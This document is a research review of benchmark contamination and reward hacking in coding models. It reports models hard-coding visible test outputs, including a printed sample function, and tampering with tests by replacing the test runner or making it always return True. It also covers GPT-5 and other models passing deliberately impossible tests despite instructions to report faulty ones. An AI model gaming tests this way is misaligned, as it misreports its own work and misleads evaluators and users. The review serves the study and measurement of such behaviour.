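A model that can state details of a published fix without seeing the project was probably trained on them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each issue, GPT-5 questioned the model for up to 15 rounds to try to elicit the published fix. GPT-5 could see the fix, so another model checked that the questions in the strongest cases had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced fixes or exact details of the descriptions for at least some issues.

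The published examples are not equally strong evidence of recall. Gemini received only an issue's identification number and returned the faulty line, the corrected line and the line numbers. It could not have worked these out from the identification number. GPT-5.2 received a hint that Django should not query its database when the username is missing. It produced a check for a missing username or password, which matched the published fix, but a programmer might have added the password check without having seen that fix.

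Claude quoted a comment from Astropy, a library for astronomers, word for word. The comment was in the library before the fix deleted it, so the quotation shows that Claude had seen Astropy's code, but not that it had seen the fix. The question also said that the fix stopped an automatic conversion, so Claude could have inferred which lines to delete.

Chen and colleagues revealed each issue's description to a model a piece at a time, from general to specific. They had people judge the answers and recorded when the model supplied details it had not yet been given. Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65 per cent of the issues, and recalled parts of the fix or its tests on more than 18 per cent. The lower figure is the better guide to recalled solutions, because the higher one includes issues where the model identified only the file or function that the fix affected.

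Such questions can show that a model has seen a fix, but not that it uses the fix in normal work. A model may also draw on a solution while programming even if it fails to recite it when asked. One of OpenAI's examples comes closer to showing use. The hidden tests for a Django issue required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for, so a programmer who didn't know the fix would have had to guess it. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter in its reasoning while solving the issue, and noted that it might have been added around Django 4.1.

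### How laboratories now use SWE-bench

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. It gave faulty tests as a second reason. Its reviewers had examined 138 issues that an earlier model often failed and found serious problems with 82 of them (59.4 per cent). OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same questioning had found fewer and milder cases of recall. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit suggested that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro tasks were also broken.

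Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, still reports both benchmarks, with scores of 96.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 79.2 per cent on SWE-bench Pro. Opus 5 failed about 20 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, so it must have passed at least 60 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered seriously flawed. It may have recalled requirements that the descriptions left out, or inferred them from the surrounding code. The reviewers may also have overestimated how badly the flaws affect a strong model.

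Anthropic has screened for memorised solutions. *SWE Atlas* reports that the headline scores in the release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 excluded issues with signs of memorisation. Anthropic also screened the results of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *SWE-bench*, an online summary of that work, a Claude model estimated the probability that each fix was memorised, looking for copied code and distinctive comments. If it flagged any model's fix, the researchers removed that issue from every model's score.

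With a cutoff of 0.7, the screening removed 8 to 15 per cent of the issues and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. That lead had been 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified. Memorised code is therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement, although the screening could miss solutions that use a memorised approach but are written differently.

### Recall and the stages of training

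A model can learn to recall published solutions without being rewarded for passing tests. Training it to predict text raises the probability it gives to published code, especially code that appears many times. Riddell and colleagues deliberately chose models without instruction tuning or training on human ratings, and StarCoderBase still did much better on exercises whose solutions were in its training data.

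Fine-tuning on example solutions can make a model's code resemble published solutions even more. Zhang and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce BigCodeBench's reference solutions and another with rewards for passing all of a task's tests. They then tested both on 228 tasks that neither had seen in this training. The numbers of solved tasks below are calculated from the published percentages.

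| Version | Original tasks solved | Altered tasks solved | Similarity | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 59 | 37 | 0.192 | 0.072 |
| Trained on reference solutions | 63 | 35 | 0.409 | 0.182 |
| Trained with rewards | 61 | 39 | 0.222 | 0.080 |

Training on reference solutions more than doubled the index, but the model solved only two fewer altered tasks. Most of the increase came from higher similarity, since the index would have risen only to 0.085 if similarity had stayed at 0.192. The model had not trained on these 228 tasks, so it could not have memorised their answers during this stage. Presumably it had learned to write in the style of the reference solutions.

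Two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters showed the same pattern, and their index kept rising with longer training. At the point where the researchers would normally have stopped, the code model solved 40.8 per cent of the original tasks and had an index of 0.186. After further training, it solved 42.5 per cent and its index was 0.222.

Training with rewards left the index close to its starting level in all three models. The reward depended only on passing the tests, so resembling the reference solution did not increase it. But the tests matched the tasks during this training, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when tests are weak enough that a recalled solution to a different problem also passes.

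## How often it happens with and without reward optimisation

A model can learn to recall published solutions from text prediction alone. It might also learn to hard-code outputs this way, or it might do so only after training rewards it for passing tests. Published rates seldom show which is true, because they come from models at different stages of training and count different behaviours.

Hard-coding and tampering need separate counts. A model that hard-codes only needs to see the expected outputs, and it leaves the tests unchanged. Tampering means changing the tests, or the code that runs them, so that a wrong program passes, which is possible only if the model has some way to alter them.

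| Model | Stage | Behaviour counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 137B model (2021) | Base | Hard-coding | At most about 1% of programs |
| PaLM 62B | Extra training on code, then selection on tests | Hard-coding | Many of the wrong programs that matched the examples; no count |
| CodeT5 770M | Repeated fine-tuning on its own passing programs | Hard-coding | No count |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | Presumably no RLVR | Hard-coding (listing labels) | 0 of 1,000 answers each |
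| Ministral 3, three sizes | Rewards from a judge, no RLVR | Hard-coding (listing labels) | 0 of 1,000 answers each |
| OLMo 3 32B | RLVR | Hard-coding (listing labels) | 0 of 1,000 answers |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Longer RLVR | Hard-coding (listing labels) | 13 of 1,000 answers |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | Presumably RLVR | Hard-coding (listing labels) | 83 of 1,000 answers |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumably RLVR | Hard-coding (listing labels) | 368 of 1,000 answers |
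| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Before the experiment's training | Hard-coding | 4% of programs that passed the visible tests |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | After fine-tuning and RLVR | Hard-coding | 41% of programs that passed the visible tests |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Before the experiment's training | Hard-coding | 3% of programs that passed the visible tests |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | After fine-tuning and RLVR | Hard-coding | 38% of programs that passed the visible tests |
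| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Fine-tuned on data with 1.2% cheating | Tampering | Nearly 0% of answers |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | The same fine-tuning, then RLVR | Tampering | 96% of answers |
| Qwen3 4B | Before the experiment's RLVR | Tampering | About 0% of answers |
| Qwen3 4B | After RLVR | Tampering | 79% of answers |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | Before the experiment's RLVR | Failing extra tests for any reason | 15.3% of programs that passed the usual tests |
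| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | Last quarter of RLVR | Failing extra tests for any reason | 15.2% of programs that passed the usual tests |

The figure for Google's model is the upper limit calculated earlier from Austin and colleagues' results, and the Woodall program is the only example they published. Their 12 per cent estimate counts errors of every kind, not just hard-coding.

### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

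The train puzzles in Helff and colleagues' study are well suited to counting hard-coding because a list of labels passes the original check but fails after the renaming. Each model answered 1,000 puzzles once, 250 at each of four difficulty levels.

The models hard-coded mostly on the difficult puzzles. At the hardest level, GPT-5 nano listed labels in 184 of 250 answers and found a real rule for 3 per cent of the puzzles. GPT-5 mini, at high reasoning effort, listed labels in 59 answers and found a real rule for 44 per cent. The full GPT-5 listed labels four times across all 1,000 puzzles.

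GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 never answered with a list of labels, although they had many opportunities to do so. GPT-4o solved at most 2 per cent of the puzzles at each of the two harder levels, and such a list would have passed every puzzle it failed. None of its 1,000 answers was a list of labels, so its true rate of giving one on these puzzles is probably below 0.3 per cent.

Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR, but RLVR does not always produce it. In their counts, two OLMo 3 models trained with RLVR never listed labels, and neither did GPT-5 mini at low reasoning effort. Longer reasoning may therefore matter as well as training. GPT-4o wrote about 300 tokens per puzzle, compared with about 13,000 for GPT-5 mini at high effort. But long reasoning isn't sufficient, because the smaller OLMo 3 model wrote nearly 18,000 tokens per puzzle and never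 listed labels.

The models without RLVR may still have had other reward training. Helff and colleagues list Ministral as trained on a judge's scores, and they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Their categories cover only reinforcement learning for reasoning, so GPT-4o could still have learned from human ratings. Ministral's zeros are also weaker evidence than GPT-4o's, because only about half of Ministral's answers were valid logic programs.

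The training experiment gives better evidence about cause. It started from a version of OLMo 3 7B already trained on worked reasoning and on pairs of better and worse answers, but not yet with RLVR. One copy was rewarded for correct labels on the original puzzle, and the other for correct labels after the renaming. The maximum reward was 10.

For the first copy, the scores from the two checkers rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original puzzles kept climbing while the score after renaming levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart. For the second copy, the two scores stayed together throughout. There was only one run with each checker, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The result fits the comparison between OLMo 3 32B, which never listed labels, and OLMo 3.1, which had more RLVR and listed them 13 times.

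### Fine-tuning on programs that pass

A developer can also reward a model without reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning it on those of its own programs that pass the tests. This is the method that van der Vleuten (2023), in *Dr. Boot*, applied to CodeT5, a small model that had previously learned only to predict code. The procedure used the 374 training exercises in MBPP:

1. The model writes one program for each exercise.
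2. If the program passes all three tests, it goes into a training set. If it fails, the published solution goes in instead.
3. A fresh copy of the original model learns from this set.
4. The new copy writes the programs for the next round, and the process repeats for nine rounds.

At first, the prompts contained all three tests. The model began to write an if-statement for each one, and it scored highly. These programs passed, so they were added to the next training set, and the next copy of the model learned to do the same. Because every round started from the original model, the behaviour could only have spread through the programs in the training set.

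Van der Vleuten stopped this by showing the model only one test while still checking its programs with all three. A program that stored the visible answer would then usually fail, and the published solution would replace it. The thesis reports no rate of hard-coding before or after this change. It shows that a model can learn to hard-code without reinforcement learning. However, the procedure is still a simple form of reward optimisation, because the tests determine which of its own programs the model learns from.

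On APPS, a larger collection of contest problems, models that saw the example tests in the descriptions also overfitted to them. Many of these examples were also used to select the training programs, and in at least 89 of 1,951 problems the visible and hidden tests were identical. Van der Vleuten therefore removed the examples from the training prompts.

### A few cheating examples

Fine-tuning can also pass on cheating from another model. In *Countdown-Code*, a model has to combine numbers such as 6, 83, 96 and 10 to reach a target such as 57. It receives one file for its answer and another containing the test, and can edit both.

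The researchers collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. In about 1.2 per cent of these, fewer than 200, o4-mini had cheated, for example by making the test always return True. Nobody had asked it to cheat. A filter that checks only for a pass can't remove such solutions.

The researchers first gave eight small Qwen and Llama models RLVR without showing them o4-mini's solutions, and two learned to cheat. They then took models that had not learned to cheat, fine-tuned them on those solutions and gave them the same RLVR. Just after fine-tuning, the models still cheated on almost no answers. During RLVR, several began to cheat within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B eventually cheated on more than 96 per cent of answers. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

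When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 7B hardly cheated during the same RLVR. Those few solutions had therefore led this model to cheat, even though testing it before RLVR would have found almost nothing wrong.

The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5 7B almost always replaced the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5 3B, which learned from rewards alone, left the test unchanged and altered the puzzle. In one case, it could not reach 57, so it changed the target to 175, which equals 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

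### Learning to tamper from rewards alone

Another experiment trained Qwen3 4B on programming-contest problems. A function called `run_tests` checked each program, but a flaw in the setup let the model's code replace this function with its own version. Before training, the model cheated in this way, or tried to, in 0.09 per cent of its answers.

The model found the flaw after 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, it was replacing the function and submitting a wrong program in 79 per cent of its answers. In another 14 per cent, it replaced the function even though its program was correct. A copy trained without the flaw rarely cheated, so ordinary programming practice did not cause the change.

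Training on flawed tests does not always teach models to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 750 problems with 26 kinds of exploitable flaw. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for flaws. Many apparent cheats were genuine attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that weak tests had missed.

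The results may differ because replacing `run_tests` worked on every problem, whereas a trick that worked on one of EleutherAI's problems might not work on the next. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models don't readily carry cheating from one problem to another. After fine-tuning on 13 kinds of exploit, Qwen3 32B used other kinds less than 5 per cent of the time unless asked to, compared with about 25 per cent for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B. When the prompt asked them to cheat, both models used them about 35 per cent of the time.

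### From tampering to hard-coding

Training on one kind of cheating can increase another. After training on the number game, *Countdown-Code* tested three of its models on HumanEval tasks with up to three visible tests. It used GPT-5 nano to flag programs that passed these tests but copied the test values or returned a constant chosen to pass. For the two Qwen2.5 models in the table, the flagged share of passing programs rose from 3 or 4 per cent before training to about 40 per cent after it.

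One task asks for the sum of certain transformed numbers in a list. After RLVR, Qwen3 8B wrote this program, which contains both visible tests and nothing else of use:

```
def sum_squares(lst):
    if lst == [1, 2, 3]:
        return 6
    elif lst == [1, 4, 9]:
        return 14
    else:
        return 0
```

Another task asks for the largest number that divides n and is smaller than n. The visible tests used 3 and 7, which are both prime, so the correct answer was 1 each time. Qwen2.5 7B wrote a function that returned 1 for every input, and added a comment that it was overriding the implementation to make the test pass.

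Most of Qwen3 8B's increase came from the reward stage, RLVR, which raised its rate from 3 per cent after fine-tuning to 17 per cent. On harder contest problems, the three models' rates after RLVR were between 10 and 14 per cent.

The low starting rates are uncertain. GPT-5 nano and human reviewers agreed on only 75 to 80 per cent of the HumanEval programs they both labelled, which the two Qwen2.5 models wrote before training. The prompt also told the models that they would be rewarded only if the tests passed, which could encourage hard-coding at every stage. Although *Countdown-Code* calls the starting models "base", Qwen2.5 7B Instruct had already learned to follow instructions, so its 3 per cent is not a rate for a model trained only on text.

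### Whether ordinary weak tests teach cheating

In the experiments where cheating spread quickly, one trick worked on many tasks. The weaknesses in ordinary test suites are usually more specific. For example, a suite might accept a wrong program for one exercise because it doesn't test an empty list, but that program doesn't help with the next exercise.

Zhang tested whether a model also learns to cheat from such weaknesses, and set the main questions and methods before collecting the results. Zhang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B on the same 250 MBPP exercises, with five runs of 400 steps for each copy. One copy was rewarded for passing the usual tests, and the other for passing the extra tests in the extended suite.

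If the first copy had learned to exploit the usual tests, the share of its rewarded programs that failed the extra tests should have grown during training. That share was 14.5 per cent in the first quarter of training and 15.2 per cent in the last, compared with 15.3 per cent among passing programs before training. On 292 new exercises, the first copy scored 0.2 percentage points below the second, and the true difference was probably no more than 0.75 points.

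The training method helps explain this. It samples eight programs for each exercise and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Passing programs earn the same reward whether they are correct or wrong, so the risk is greatest when every passing program in a group is wrong, because training then reinforces only wrong programs. This happened in 12 to 14 per cent of the groups with at least one passing program, but the overall share of wrong programs did not grow.

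When Zhang repeated the experiment with two other models of about the same size, the share stayed level in one and fell slightly in the other. Runs of 800 steps also showed no growth, although for one of the models, Llama 3.2 1B, they had a less than even chance of detecting a rise of about four points.

Ordinary false positives therefore did not lead these small models to cheat. The experiment can't rule out that a larger model might recognise a weak test and exploit it deliberately. But small size alone doesn't prevent hard-coding, since the even smaller CodeT5 learned to hard-code MBPP's tests when all three were visible.

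### Reward-trained models and impossible tests

The experiments above used small models because researchers can train those themselves. With leading models, researchers usually have access only to the finished version, and they measure how often it cheats on tasks that have no honest solution.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests for 349 software issues and 103 contest problems so that they contradicted the descriptions. They told the models to follow the description and to stop and report any faulty test, so they counted every pass as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the software issues when one expected output was wrong, and 54 per cent when two tests contradicted each other. It passed 2.9 per cent of the contest problems when one expected output was wrong.

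These totals include both hard-coding and tampering. Claude Opus 4 classified the successful attempts on the software issues. When one output was wrong, OpenAI's models mostly wrote special cases for the tests, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. So most of GPT-5's 76 per cent was probably hard-coding, whereas a similar total for a Claude model would have been mostly tampering.

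Some attempts neither stored an answer nor changed the tests. On one issue, two tests required the same error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 satisfied both by changing the project's code so that the error code counted as equal to any string.

The cheating rate depended heavily on the prompt. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under one prompt and 1 per cent under the strictest, which told it to stop if it found a faulty test. A single rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will hard-code in ordinary use. Zhong and colleagues did not test base models, so it is unclear from their rates how much of the cheating came from rewards.

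In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, such as DeepSeek V3 and R1, developers had made the second model from the first by adding reinforcement learning for reasoning. Across eight tasks, the second model exploited flaws more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 per cent.

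The rate rose by an average of 301 per cent on the three coding tasks, roughly quadrupling. In two of these tasks, the model had to pass a set of tests that included a wrong one. The third was a data-entry task with a missing instruction, where exploiting the flaw meant inventing an answer, so the 301 per cent does not measure hard-coding alone. Some of the increase may also reflect greater ability, because the earlier models had more trouble getting far enough in the data-entry task to exploit the flaw.

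The smallest increase was between two OLMo 3 models. The first had already been trained on written reasoning from two reward-trained models, R1 and QwQ, and may have picked up some of their habits, as the small Qwen models did from o4-mini. That would leave less room for an increase.

*Reward Hacking*, an online summary, gives some results from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. On impossible coding problems, Mythos Preview cheated 37.5 per cent of the time, or 20.0 per cent when the prompt told it not to. The figures for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0 and 37.5 per cent. These figures combine hard-coding and tampering, so each is only an upper limit on hard-coding. But they show that a newer model with reward training can cheat less than an older one.

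### What selection alone can do

Selecting programs that pass the visible tests increases the share that are hard-coded, especially on hard tasks. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of a model's programs is hard-coded and passes the visible tests, and that all other passing programs are correct. On an easy task where 1 program in 10 is correct, there are 100 correct programs for every hard-coded one, so about 1 per cent of the passing programs are hard-coded. On a hard task where only 1 program in 1,000 is correct, half of the passing programs are hard-coded.

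Even with the same model, the chance of receiving a hard-coded program depends on the number of attempts. On the hard task, a user who asks for one program has a 0.1 per cent chance of receiving a hard-coded program that passes. If the system writes 10 programs and returns one that passes, the chance is about 1 per cent. With 1,000 programs it is about 43 per cent.

This effect can't explain why hard-coding increased with difficulty in the train puzzles, because Helff and colleagues measured hard-coded answers as a share of all answers, not only those that passed. GPT-5 nano did list labels more often on harder puzzles.

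*Countdown-Code* reports hard-coding on HumanEval as a share of passing programs, so the figure could rise simply because a model wrote fewer correct programs after training. Qwen2.5-Coder's share rose from 4 to 41 per cent. For that to happen without more hard-coding, the number of other passing programs would have had to fall by about 94 per cent. A fall that large is unlikely, so the model probably hard-coded more often after training.

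A quantilizer, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how much selection can increase a rare behaviour. It starts from a base distribution, which here means all the programs a model might write and how likely it is to write each one. It ranks the programs by score and then picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. A program inside that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and a program outside it is never chosen. For any behaviour b, therefore,

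probability of b after selection ≤ (probability of b before selection) / q

When q is 1 per cent, no behaviour can become more than 100 times as likely. Hard-coding that starts at 0.1 per cent can therefore rise to at most 10 per cent, and this limit holds even if nobody knows which programs are hard-coded.

The hard task above reaches the limit. The top 1 per cent of 1,000 programs is 10 programs: the correct one, the hard-coded one and 8 that fail. A quantilizer returns each of the two passing programs 10 per cent of the time. On the easy task, all 10 programs pass. If the quantilizer breaks ties at random, it returns a hard-coded program only about 1 per cent of the time, well below the limit.

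On the hard task, the protected system, the quantilizer, returns a failing program 80 per cent of the time. A user who rejects the failures and tries again loses the protection, because half of the programs they finally accept will be hard-coded, the same share as if the system had kept only passing programs from the start. Keeping only passing programs is equivalent to setting q to the pass rate, here 0.2 per cent, which can make hard-coding 500 times as likely.

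Reward training can have an even larger effect. In the experiment with the replaceable `run_tests` function, reward training raised attempts to replace it from 0.09 per cent of answers to about 93 per cent, roughly a thousandfold increase. A quantilizer could produce that increase only with q below 0.1 per cent. Reward training can also produce answers that the original model would never write, which a quantilizer can't do.

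Training can sample far more answers than a test does. If a model hard-codes 1 answer in 10,000, a test of 1,000 answers has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no hard-coded answers. A training run that samples 100,000 answers would contain about ten on average, and each one that passes could earn a reward.
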